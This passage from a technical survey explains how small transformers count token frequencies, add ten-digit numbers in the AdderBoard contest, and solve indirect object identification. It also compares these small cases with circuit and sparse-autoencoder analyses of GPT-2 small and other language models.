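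A model that writes its answer in several steps can use the same head for several choices. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a one-layer model that retrieves the K nearest neighbours one at a time. Its QK circuit multiplies similarity to the query by a large α, as before. After each step, the model adds the retrieved item's position vector to the query, and the QK circuit multiplies any match in position by about −2α. Similarities between vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2, so this penalty ranks retrieved items below the rest, and the head selects the next nearest.

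## Counting repeated tokens when the alphabet exceeds the embedding dimension

In the histogram task, a model outputs, at each position, how often that position's token occurs in the whole sequence. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. Every copy of a token must contribute to its count, whereas a head that searches a list has to single out one item.

Softmax attention is poorly suited to counting because it computes averages. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) that writing a sequence twice in a row doubles every count but leaves every average unchanged. The model therefore needs position vectors, a special token or a fixed sequence length to count.

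In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied a one-layer model with one head, no position vectors and a small feed-forward layer. Its input sequences had a fixed length L and an alphabet of T different tokens. They found two ways to count, which differ mainly in how many neurons the feed-forward layer needs.

### Comparing tokens or keeping an inventory

In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens. Suppose every token has its own perpendicular direction, which requires d ≥ T, and a special start token comes before the sequence. Each position gives a score of 1 to the start token and to every copy of its own token, and 0 to everything else. If there are k copies, the start token's attention weight is

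e / ((k + 1)e + L − k)

For L = 10, this weight is 0.188 with one copy, 0.168 with two and 0.152 with three. A single hidden neuron can extract it, whichever token the model is counting. The output layer then scores each possible count with its own linear function of the neuron's value, chosen so that the right count scores highest, much as in the width-2 solution to the pair task.

Without a softmax, the model doesn't need the start token, because attention adds up scores instead of averaging. One construction gives all tokens a shared extra direction, so that two copies of a token score T + 3 and two different tokens score T + 2. With T = 32 and L = 10, the total along the shared direction is 341 + k, and one neuron can subtract the 341. This method doesn't work with a softmax, because the weights sum to 1 and the total along any shared direction is then the same for every input.

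In inventory-based counting, the feed-forward layer compares tokens, using one hidden neuron for each token in the alphabet. Attention can simply average all the positions. For A B D D B B, the average contains 1/6 of A's vector, 1/2 of B's and 1/3 of D's. At a position that holds B, the residual connection adds B's own vector, which raises the B component to 1.5. Every neuron subtracts 1, so only the B neuron stays positive, at 0.5. Multiplying by the length, 6, gives the correct count of 3.

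When token vectors are orthogonal, relation-based and inventory-based counting both need an embedding dimension d at least as large as the alphabet size T. Relation-based counting needs one hidden neuron, while inventory-based counting needs T. A softmax model without a start token has to use inventory-based counting.

### Four tokens in two dimensions

When the embedding dimension d is smaller than the alphabet size T, sequences with different token counts can have the same average embedding. For example, four tokens A, B, C and D can be placed in order at right angles around a circle centered at the origin. Under even attention, ACAC and ACBD both average to zero, so the model can't tell from the average whether A occurs twice or once.

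Now let A attend with scores of β times the dot product. In ACAC, each A scores β and each C scores −β. The head's output along A's direction is

(2e^β − 2e^(−β)) / (2e^β + 2e^(−β)) = tanh β

In ACBD, B and D score 0 and their vectors cancel, but they still take up attention weight:

(e^β − e^(−β)) / (e^β + e^(−β) + 2) = tanh(β/2)

At β = 2 the two outputs are 0.96 and 0.76, so one softmax head separates the sequences.

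Separating these two sequences is easier than counting in general. The table gives the range of outputs along A for all sequences of length 4 that contain A.

| Copies of A | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 to 0.25 | −0.05 to 0.35 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.62 | 0.88 to 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.78 to 0.83 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 0.5 the ranges don't overlap, so three thresholds recover every count of A. By symmetry the same holds for B, C and D, and four hidden neurons can serve as the inventory. At β = 2 the ranges overlap again. For example, ACCC has one A and gives 0.90, while AABB has two and gives 0.88.

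Larger weights eventually hurt because A then attends only to copies of itself, and the average of any number of copies is the same vector. The gap between ACAC and ACBD peaks at 0.30 near β = 1.1 and falls below 0.0001 at β = 10, where reading the count would take much finer precision. A start token that scores as high as a matching token removes this problem, because its attention weight approaches 1/(k + 1) as β grows, where k is the number of copies of A. This limit is 1/3 for ACAC and 1/2 for ACBD.

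### How many dimensions the constructions need

Counts are whole numbers, so they can be recovered despite a little interference. Let L be the sequence length and μ the largest overlap between two different token vectors of length 1. Under even attention, each token that differs from the one being counted can shift the count by up to μ in either direction. To distinguish one copy from two, the largest possible estimate for one copy must be below the smallest possible estimate for two, so 1 + (L − 1)μ < 2 − (L − 2)μ, or μ < 1/(2L − 3).

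Dot-product attention without a softmax tolerates more interference if the feed-forward layer stores an inventory. The overlap then enters both the attention score and the readout, so each of the other tokens adds at most μ². The condition relaxes to μ < 1/√(L − 1).

The Welch bound states that T vectors in d dimensions have a largest overlap of at least √((T − d)/(d(T − 1))). Behrens and colleagues used it to turn these conditions into dimensions:

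| Attention | Hidden neurons | Embedding dimension | T = 32, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | T | T(2L − 3)² / (T − 1 + (2L − 3)²) | 29 |
| Dot products, no softmax | 1 | one more than for even weights | 30 |
| Dot products, no softmax | T | T(L − 1) / (T + L − 2) | 8 |
| Softmax with start token | 1 | log₂(T + 1) + 2 | 8 |

All results are rounded up. The paper prints 7 for the last two rows, but its formulas give 8. These sizes come from constructions and are not lower bounds. The first three rows assume that vectors attaining the Welch bound exist. Behrens and colleagues didn't find such vectors for 29 or 30 dimensions, and their working model for the third row has 12 dimensions instead of 8.

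The softmax construction writes each token's number in binary and uses the digits as the token's vector. The vectors of different tokens can overlap heavily, but a large β makes the attention weights between different tokens negligible. The paper states the same dimension for a softmax model with T hidden neurons and no start token. Its argument for raising β doesn't apply there, because without a start token, the output of sharp attention no longer depends on the count.

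With a start token, four dimensions are enough for an alphabet of any size if two of them place the tokens on a circle, but this requires a larger β. For 32 tokens and a sequence length of 10, the binary codes need a β of about 21, while tokens spaced evenly around a circle need about 114 because a token's dot product with its neighbour is nearly the same as with itself. Longer sequences also require finer precision, because the weights 1/(k + 1) for consecutive counts near 1,000 differ by only about one millionth.

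### What training found

Behrens and colleagues trained each architecture on sequences of length 10 drawn from an alphabet of T = 32 tokens. They varied the embedding dimension d and the number of hidden neurons from 1 to 128, with five runs per setting. When d was at least T, the results matched the constructions. Models with a start token and dot-product models without a softmax reached or came close to 100% accuracy with very few hidden neurons. Softmax models without a start token, and models whose attention ignores the tokens, needed about as many hidden neurons as there are tokens in the alphabet.

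The trained models also seem to use the predicted methods. One softmax model with a start token, 45 dimensions and two hidden neurons reached 99.9% accuracy. When the researchers fed artificial mixtures of token vectors into its feed-forward layer, the predicted count followed the start token's share and hardly depended on the other tokens. In inventory models, the predicted count depended mainly on the current token's share. It is less clear how models large enough for both methods count, and Behrens and colleagues suggest that some may combine them.

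Several architectures came close to perfect accuracy with fewer dimensions than tokens. Softmax models with a start token did especially well, and the smallest successful models were close to the size the binary construction predicts. Freezing the embeddings at random values made these narrow models worse, so training had found better arrangements than random ones. But no run learned the four-dimensional solution that the researchers built by hand, and they suspect the precision it requires makes it hard to learn.

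Longer sequences were harder to handle than the formulas suggest. With 30 tokens per sequence and the same training budget, even models with ample dimensions did badly. Adding a second layer only slightly widened the range of sizes that worked.

### What happens as the alphabet grows

Yehudai and colleagues studied a similar task in which the model counts only how many times the last token appears. Their "histogram" solution is an inventory method that works when the embedding dimension d is at least the alphabet size T. When the alphabet is at least twice as large as the dimension, some pair of token vectors must overlap by at least 1/√(2d − 1). In 64 dimensions, 50 copies of one token in that pair can therefore shift the count of the other by 4.4 or more.

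Their second solution, CountAttend, works once d exceeds roughly log T. The last token attends sharply to its own copies, and a position marker lets the model read the weight on the last position, which is 1/k, where k is the count. The feed-forward layer must then turn 1/k into k. As with parity, this takes a number of ReLU neurons proportional to L, because the curve that maps 1/k to k needs a new bend every few counts. Behrens and colleagues need only one neuron because their output layer has a separate output for every count, so that layer grows with the number of possible counts instead.

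CountAttend shows that counting can still be possible when the alphabet size T exceeds d. Yehudai and colleagues argue that the weights must then grow polynomially with T. If all token vectors have length at most R, at least two lie within 2R/(T^(1/d) − 1) of each other, and the network has to magnify the difference between them. But any two such vectors are at most 2R apart, so the bound guarantees a closer pair only when T exceeds 2^d. For d = 64, that is more than 10¹⁹ tokens. The argument is sound for very narrow models, but it doesn't establish a threshold at d = T.

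There is a firmer limit on computing how many times the most frequent token occurs. If Alice and Bob each write one token for every member of their own set, some token occurs twice exactly when the sets overlap. By the same reasoning as for 3-grams, a one-layer model therefore needs H·d·p to grow at least in proportion to the smaller of T and L.

Yehudai and colleagues trained models with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on alphabets of up to 512 tokens. The error relative to the expected count rose steadily with alphabet size until the models did no better than always guessing the average. Wider models reached that point at larger alphabet sizes, as did models with more layers and heads. In their abstract, they describe a strict drop at the theoretical threshold, but their results look more like a gradual decline. Every model trained for 3,000 steps, so each token appeared less often in larger alphabets,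 which may explain part of the decline.

### The cost of length alone

In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) removed alphabet size as a factor by having a model count spaces among identical letters. The model has one softmax head and a linear readout whose output, when rounded, must equal the count.

Suppose the letters get almost no attention and the end-of-sequence token gets γ times as much as one space. With n spaces, the head's output is a fraction n/(n + γ) of the way from the end-of-sequence vector to the space vector. Each extra space moves the output less than the one before, so a linear readout works only if γ is large enough to make these steps almost equal. Multiplying the fraction by γ gives n with an error of n²/(n + γ). Counting to 100 this way with an error below one half requires a γ of about 20,000, and the readout must magnify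 each step by γ.

In general, the magnification grows as L². It can be split between two vectors, each of which must then grow in proportion to L. Layer normalisation after attention reduces each vector's growth to L^(3/4) if the normalisation scale is learned, but raises it to L^(3/2) if the scale is fixed. With a separate output for each count, the lengths of all vectors can stay bounded, but the margins shrink as L grows. Longer sequences therefore require larger weights or higher precision, even with only two symbols.

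### Counting in current language models

Recent tests of language models vary the length much more than the alphabet. Yehudai and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on arrays of up to 30 numbers. Errors rose with length, and rose faster when the arrays had more distinct numbers. But the arrays had at most eight distinct numbers, and these models have thousands of dimensions, so interference can't explain the errors.

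Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to a certain length and then collapsed. That length was 50 items for the median model, 317 for Claude Fable 5 and 627 for the best model. Changing only the symbol or the separator could alter a model's limit severalfold.

Letting the models reason before answering left the median limit unchanged across 77 pairs of settings. In contrast, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found that reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points when models counted records scattered through a long text. Without reasoning, median accuracy in short passages fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. The studies probably differ because a model can list distinct records one by one,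 attending to each in turn, whereas a note about one of fifty identical items doesn't identify which item it refers to.

In *The Position Curse* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items without error, while the 2-billion version was correct 78% of the time. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that errors differ between models. Some Qwen and Gemma models tend to replace odd counts with nearby even ones, while Llama tends to count too low.

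Attention may not cause these failures. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models a list of ten repeated words. Three answered 8 or 14, though a linear readout could recover the correct count from their residual streams. In each of the three, a late feed-forward block wrote the wrong answer, and removing that block changed the output.

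However, a readable count need not be the one the model uses. Dai and Fan edited the readable direction at the last token in six open-weight models, and the answer almost never changed. Shifting the same direction across the positions of the items changed the answer in three of the six.

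## Adding ten-digit numbers with very few parameters

To add two long numbers, a transformer must find the two digits in each column, add them and include any carry from the column before. The highest digit of the answer can depend on every digit below it, as parity depends on every bit. But a model that writes the answer one digit at a time, lowest digit first, can use the same heads for every column, because the digit it has just written shows whether there is a carry.

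Entrants in AdderBoard, a public contest that began in early 2026, try to build a transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with as few parameters as possible. The contest grew out of a test in which the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos gave two AI coding agents the same task. Claude Code trained a model with 6,080 parameters, and Codex trained one with 1,644.

### Rules and records

An entry must get at least 99% of 10,010 sums right, made up of 10,000 random sums and ten edge cases. It must use self-attention and write its answer one token at a time. The program that runs the model must be generic, so it cannot pair up digits or store a carry itself. Entrants may choose any fixed input format, including the order of the digits.

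Each distinct parameter counts once, even if the model uses it in several places. The count includes learned position vectors but not fixed ones, such as sines and cosines. Papailiopoulos ranks hand-coded models separately from trained ones, whose weights must come from a general learning method.

A carry passes through a column unchanged only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Only about 0.3% of random sums have a carry that passes through three such columns in a row, so a model could fail on all of them and still meet the 99% threshold. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) mentions an earlier one-layer model with three heads that failed on rare long carries such as 77778 + 22222. The leading AdderBoard entries get every test sum right.

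The records fell quickly. When ks2048 (2026) posted the contest, *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, to the forum Hacker News on February 26, the records were 36 parameters for hand-coded models and 311 for trained ones. A later version of the leaderboard lists 10 and 62, by lokimorty and tbukic. In March, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) described a trained model with 57 parameters. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a hand-coded model with 5. It passed the contest's checking program, and Ganesan submitted it to the repository. Ganesan gives the previous hand-coded record as 10 under strict counting, or 6 if a disputed entry counts.

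### A model with five parameters

An AI agent in Ganesan's system designed the five-parameter model in eight minutes for $1.05. The model has one attention layer with two heads. It represents each digit by a single number, the digit multiplied by ω = 2π/10, or 36°. It represents positions as points on a circle with 11 steps, which takes two more coordinates but no parameters.

The input is the first number with its lowest digit first, a 0, the second number in the same order, and another 0. The model then appends the answer one digit at a time. Matching digits of the two numbers are 11 tokens apart, so they share the same place on the position circle.

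The first head attends to the point one step ahead of the current token on this circle. That point holds only the two digits of the column to be added, because the model hasn't generated that column's answer digit yet. The head averages the two digits, and a gain of g = 2 turns the average into their sum.

The second head attends to the current token's place on the circle. That place holds the two digits of the previous column and the answer digit the model has just written, which is the current token. If the two digits sum to s and the answer digit is o, the head's result is (s − o)/3 in units of ω.

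This number shows whether the previous column produced a carry. If it didn't, o equals s or s + 1, so s − o is 0 or −1. If it did, o is 10 lower, so s − o is 10 or 9. Dividing by 3 gives at least 3 with a carry and at most 0 without one. A sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, separates the cases with a threshold of 1.5.

Ganesan does not explain how o gets its minus sign. A plain average would contain s + o, which does not determine the carry. For example, s + o is 10 both when s is 5 with no carry (o = 5) and when s is 10 with a carry (o = 0). The model could get the right expression by subtracting two thirds of the current token's value, since (s + o)/3 − 2o/3 = (s − o)/3.

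To read the answer, let t be the column's sum plus the carry. The logit of digit k is

cos(ω(t − k))

Ten steps of 36° make a full circle, so a total of 12 has the same angle as 2, and the cosine is highest at k = 2. The model therefore drops the ten without a separate mechanism. The correct digit's cosine exceeds the next highest by 1 − cos 36° ≈ 0.19, as it would for any ten tokens spaced evenly around a circle. Several other entries use a parabola, as in the width-2 solution to the pair task. A parabola doesn't wrap around, so those models need neurons that subtract 10 from totals above 9.

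The table follows the model through 58 + 67. All the higher digits of both numbers are 0.

| Column | Digits | s − o from previous column | Carry | Total t | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 7 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Tens | 5 + 6 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 0 + 0 | 11 − 2 = 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thousands | 0 + 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the units column, the second head attends only to the two separating zeros, so there is no carry. The remaining seven digits are 0, and the answer is 125. Adding 1 to 9,999,999,999 works the same way, because each step looks back only one column.

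The five parameters are ω, the gain g, the threshold 1.5ω and two sharpness constants, 60 for the attention scores and 30 for the sigmoid. If the scores are 60 times the cosine of the difference in position, a token one step away gets less than 0.0001 of the weight of a matching token. None of the five values has to be exact. If the other values are right, ω can be off by 4% or g by 2% and every digit will still be correct.

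### The trained MicroAdder

MicroAdder also handles the lowest digit first. It has one layer, one head and an embedding dimension of 5, with two dimensions for the digit and three for the position. The queries and keys have width 4, the values have width 5, and the feed-forward layer has two neurons.

Zarechnev and Claude constrained the digit vectors to lie evenly spaced on a circle, and training determined the radius, starting angle and spacing. The ten digits lay on an arc of about 69°. This arrangement suits addition because the average of two vectors on a circle points halfway between them. The average for 3 and 5 therefore points in the same direction as the average for 2 and 6, but is slightly longer.

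Matching columns share a position vector here too. The head computes its attention scores from positions alone, using the same matrix for queries and keys. On its own, the shared matrix would make the scores symmetric, so the score from column 3 to column 4 would equal the score from column 4 to column 3. A learned rotation of 28° between queries and keys removes the symmetry.

The head's output matrix has rank 1, so all the information from earlier tokens must be passed on as a single number. The residual stream also contains the current token, which is usually the answer digit just written. The two neurons then detect carries. A model trained with a single neuron got only 60% of the tokens right.

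Zarechnev and Claude contradict themselves about how the model obtains the carry. In their introduction, they describe a circuit that looks ahead at the input digits because earlier answer digits are unavailable, but they later write that the 57-parameter model passes carries through its own answer. Passing carries through the answer is possible when the lowest digit comes first, since the five-parameter model does it. The weights they report do not show which account is correct. One could test this directly by replacing the digit just written with a wrong one and checking whether the next digit changes.

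They also compared the weights with those of an earlier 67-parameter version. In the smaller model, the shared normalisation layer multiplies the coordinate that increases steadily with position by 14.9 and the other four by 3.2 to 3.6. In the 67-parameter version, it mainly amplifies one of the digit coordinates. The two models learned rather different solutions, even though both have the same embedding dimension and a single head.

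The training data mattered as much as the design. Because long carries are rare in random sums, 80% of the examples at the start of training are sums with many carries, according to the *MicroAdder* repository. This share falls steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. Training also moves from short numbers to long ones. The 57-parameter model began to solve whole sums at step 44,000, shortly before the share of added carry-heavy sums reached zero.

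An earlier scheme used fewer carry-heavy sums and removed them once accuracy passed 90%. Accuracy then fell, the sums returned, and the cycle repeated. About one run in ten succeeded at 75 parameters under that scheme, while all three runs succeeded at 74 parameters under the new one. The improvement is too large to be luck, but three runs cannot establish the 100% success rate that Zarechnev and Claude claim. For the 57-parameter model, they list only one successful random seed.

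### What the parameter count leaves out

Parameter count is the number of values a model's designer left free. The one-layer entries in the table show how loosely it can track embedding dimension and head count, which describe the space in which the model computes.

| Entry | Type | Embedding dimension | Heads | Parameters in successive versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lokimorty | hand-coded | 2 | 1 | 12, 10 |
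| jacobli99 | hand-coded | 2 | 5 | 93, 28 |
| tbukic | trained | 3 | 1 | 101, 89, 86, 83, 62 |
| MicroAdder | trained | 5 | 1 | 74, 67, 57 |

Much of the reduction comes from reusing weights. In tbukic's smallest model, one matrix produces both keys and values, the output matrix is the query matrix transposed, and three numbers generate all ten digit vectors. In MicroAdder, a single 2 × 5 matrix produces the values, forms the second half of the feed-forward layer and decodes the answer. Reuse restricts which functions the model can learn, but it doesn't shrink the vectors or the attention patterns.

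Fixed position codes also carry information that the parameter count omits. The five-parameter model relies entirely on the 11-step circle to find matching digits, yet the circle adds nothing to the count. The circle's period depends on the number of digits, so numbers of a different length would need a different code. MicroAdder's count excludes ten frozen position values, which would bring its total to 67.

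Numerical precision doesn't count toward the parameter total either. In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, Alex Litzenberger describes the 36-parameter model that led the hand-coded list in February. It writes the highest digit first, so it has to compute the whole sum before it starts writing. An attention weight that shrinks tenfold with each token supplies the powers of ten, and a single number holds the running total. That number needs at least 11 decimal digits of precision, too many for the 32-bit format, so Litzenberger used 64 bits.

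Litzenberger also shows how much the parameter count depends on the counting convention. The model has 95 parameters if every nonzero weight counts, 36 without the weights that only copy a value, and 28 if the output reuses numbers from the digit embeddings. A variant with a different position code would have about 12 if embeddings were not counted. *TinyAdder*, the code for these models, includes a version that generates the digits 0 to 9 with a built-in function and has 9 parameters if each distinct value counts once. According to a comment in the code, this version stretches the rules.

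One of Ganesan's agents further reduced the five-parameter model to one parameter, ω, by writing the other four values (60, 30, 1.5 and 2) into the program as constants. The calculation did not change. The agent disclosed that a reviewer might regard the constants as hidden weights, and Ganesan's stricter counter restored the total to 5.

A separate contest on the same task closes some of these loopholes. The rules in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* count both frozen parameters and tables of numbers stored with the model. But an automatic count of this kind would still miss Ganesan's four constants, because they are in the program itself.

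### Hand-coded and trained sizes

Zarechnev and Claude calculate that training requires 1.43 times as many parameters as hand-coding, comparing their 57-parameter trained model with a 40-parameter hand-coded one. They call 36 to 40 parameters the representational floor, but this was only the smallest size they credited anyone with reaching. The factor rises to 5.7 if their model is compared with lokimorty's 10 parameters, and to 11.4 if it is compared with Ganesan's 5. Each entry proves that its size is sufficient, but nobody has proved a minimum for either list.

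The leading entries on the earlier leaderboard, with 10 and 62 parameters, are also much closer in the quantities that limit attention. Their embedding dimensions are 2 and 3, and each has one head. Most of the difference in parameter count comes from reused or fixed weights.

Past training failures have not reliably shown what is possible. Several entrants found that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters, but better methods later reduced trained models to 57 parameters. Zarechnev and Claude found that their six-dimensional model reached only 0.08% accuracy with a rank-1 output matrix, yet the same restriction worked in a five-dimensional model. The two models also differed in other ways, including the number of heads, so embedding dimension alone may not explain the different results.

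Ordinary training probably can't find some constructions. Litzenberger doubts that a transformer could learn the 36-parameter solution, because its very large logits would make training unstable and almost nobody trains with 64-bit numbers. But the five-parameter model's weights tolerate errors of a few per cent, so with the rest of the design fixed, even a random search could probably find working values. The hard part was choosing the layout, the position circle and the formula for the carry, and the parameter count doesn't include these choices.

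## What the small cases show about heads in language models

In indirect object identification, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers have analysed this task in a one-layer model with two heads and in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. We can compare the two analyses to check how well a small case predicts what a language model does.

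### Six names and two heads

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) reduced each sentence in this task to a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the model answers. After "John Mary Mary" the answer is John, and after "John Mary John" it is Mary. With six names there are 60 possible inputs. A one-layer attention-only model with an embedding dimension of 8 and two heads of width 4 answers all of them correctly. With one head of width 8, the model gives each of the two names in the input a probability of about 50%.

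A short argument explains the tie. The model adds a name's vector to a position vector, so a head writes the same thing for a name in every place, apart from a constant that depends on the place. Suppose the head treats all names alike and gives the three places the attention weights A₁, A₂ and A₃. Names that are not in the input must lose, so the head has to raise the names it attends to. If the unrepeated name comes first, it gets A₁ and the repeated one gets A₂ + A₃. If it comes second, it gets A₂ and the repeated one gets A₁ + A₃. The head therefore needs both

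A₁ > A₂ + A₃ and A₂ > A₁ + A₃

Adding these gives 0 > 2A₃, which is impossible. At best, such a head produces a tie by splitting its attention evenly between the first two places and giving none to the third. The argument does not cover heads that treat some names differently from others.

One head can both detect the right name and copy it, contrary to Adhikari's suggestion, if a name's vector in the third place is the negative of its vector elsewhere. A head attending equally to all three places would then cancel the repeated name and leave the other. The lower bounds of Rajaraman and colleagues allow any vector for each combination of token and position, so under their assumptions this task, unlike parity, does not need two heads. The model does need two, at least when the head treats names alike, because it adds position vectors to token vectors.

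Two heads can solve the task by subtraction. One head attends equally to the first two positions and writes half of each name. The other attends to the third position and writes −½ times the name there. For "John Mary Mary" the heads write ½ John + ½ Mary and −½ Mary, which leaves ½ John. Because the repeated name cancels exactly, the names can lie on a circle and a head width of 2 is enough.

The trained model's first head matches the construction, but its second head gives only about half its attention to the third place. On average, the other half goes to the unrepeated name, wherever it appears. Adhikari takes this to mean that the head identifies which names matter. A one-layer model cannot do this by looking up the repeated name. The query is fixed, as in endpoint selection, so the ratio of attention on the first place to attention on the second must be the same for "John Mary Mary"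 as for "John Mary John".

The averages do fit a ranking of names, like the rankings that heads learned in the pair task. The second head could attend to the highest-ranked name in the input, with more attention on the third place when that name occurs twice. The repeated name ranks higher in half of all inputs, which would give the reported averages. The place the head attends to would also show whether the higher-ranked name is the repeated one. The table assumes that John ranks above Mary.

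| Input | First head raises | Second head attends to | Second head raises | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary Mary | both names | John in place 1 | higher-ranked names | John |
| Mary John Mary | both names | John in place 2 | higher-ranked names | John |
| John Mary John | both names | John in place 3 | lower-ranked names | Mary |
| Mary John John | both names | John in place 3 | lower-ranked names | Mary |

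Confirming this would require the attention weights for individual pairs of names. But the reported averages already show that training did not produce pure subtraction, the solution most people would write down first.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which solved the task about as well. A simple solution exists here too, in which the first layer reverses the sign of the third name and the second layer averages the three places, with queries that need nothing from the first layer. But in the trained model, removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%. Removing it from the values lowered accuracy by 93%, and removing it from the keys by 27%.

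Every training batch contained all 60 inputs, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that either model would handle a new pair of names.

### Twenty-six heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described how GPT-2 small solves the task in ordinary English. At the time, they believed it was the largest attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. Their method, path patching, replaces what one head sends to another part of the model with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the answer suffers, the connection matters. They began at the output and worked backwards, but the circuit is easier to follow from the start:

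1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John". Others, which are induction heads, attend to the token after it. Both write a signal about where the first "John" stands.
2. At the last token, four heads attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, because they inhibit attention to the subject of the sentence.
3. The signal enters the queries of three name mover heads and steers them away from "John". They attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output.

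Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

The logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and it is higher in 99.3% of sentences. These figures compare only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies the same model and task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, 87% of the logit difference remained.

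That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing all three name movers from the model reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The circuit includes eight of these backup heads. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the larger circuit came within 0.46.

They therefore also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The results stayed close when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the logit differences of the circuit and the model diverge by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes in ways nobody could interpret.

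The circuit led to a correct prediction about when GPT-2 small fails. The circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. In such sentences the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an extra sentence repeated the subject instead.

The analysis compares two names, so it also cannot explain how the model predicts a name rather than another kind of word, as Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) point out in *Summing Up The Facts*. Wang and colleagues did not study the feed-forward layers either. The model can still do the task with almost any one of these layers removed, but not with all of those after the first removed.

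GPT-2 small and the one-layer model both keep the right name by suppressing the wrong one, but at different points. GPT-2 small changes the queries of later heads, while the one-layer model has a fixed query at the answer position and can only correct the output. GPT-2 small uses 26 heads for this task and a one-layer model can do it with two, and neither number could have been predicted from the other.

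Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be overly complex because those models learn many tasks at once. This may be true, but the symbolic task is also much easier because the repeated name is always in the same position, whereas GPT-2 small first has to identify which name occurs twice.

### Splitting a layer's output into features

Wang and colleagues treated the head as the basic unit of analysis. If language models spread attention features over several heads, as Jermyn and colleagues proposed, the head is the wrong unit. Researchers can look separately for heads that perform several functions and for single functions spread across several heads.

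Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked for both in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector as the sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and each direction is a candidate feature. The researchers trained theirs on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one vector, so each direction has one block of numbers per head. The norm of a block indicates how strongly that head writes the feature.

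Researchers read the ten autoencoder features that each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small writes most strongly. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two unrelated tasks. They confirmed one case without the autoencoder. Head 2 in layer 10 both copies digits and completes web addresses, and removing it harms both tasks more than removing any other head in that layer. The 90% estimate is less certain than this case because it depends on human judgement and on autoencoders that reconstruct the layers' outputs imperfectly.

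A head can do several jobs without superposition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains why heads differ from neurons in this respect. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head of width 64 can write along 64 independent directions, so it can give each job its own direction, and later layers can distinguish the jobs from that head alone.

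Kissane and colleagues also found that heads that appear to do the same job can differ. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and it was unclear why. The features suggested that one specialises in long matches, where at least two tokens in a row have occurred before. On random repeated tokens, that head's attention to the predicted token rises from below 0.3 for a single matching token to above 0.7 for longer matches. The other head's attention is already about 0.7 for a single matching token. When the researchers shortened long matches in real text to one token, the first head's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's was still 0.43.

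Kissane and colleagues also worked out what the signal about the first "John" contains, which Wang and colleagues had not determined when they described the circuit. The features suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and". To test this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of the induction layers with output from sentences that had different names and extra text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%.

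### Thousands of narrow heads in place of twelve

An autoencoder of this kind describes a layer's output but doesn't explain why its heads attend where they do. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, a 2025 paper by a team at Fudan University, introduced low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which replaces the heads.

A Lorsa head reads one direction w_v of the residual stream and writes one direction w_o, so its OV circuit has rank 1. At position i, the head's activation is a single number:

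z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

The layer has far more heads than the original. At each position it keeps only the K heads with the largest activations and adds up their outputs z_i w_o. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the original layer's output.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
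| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
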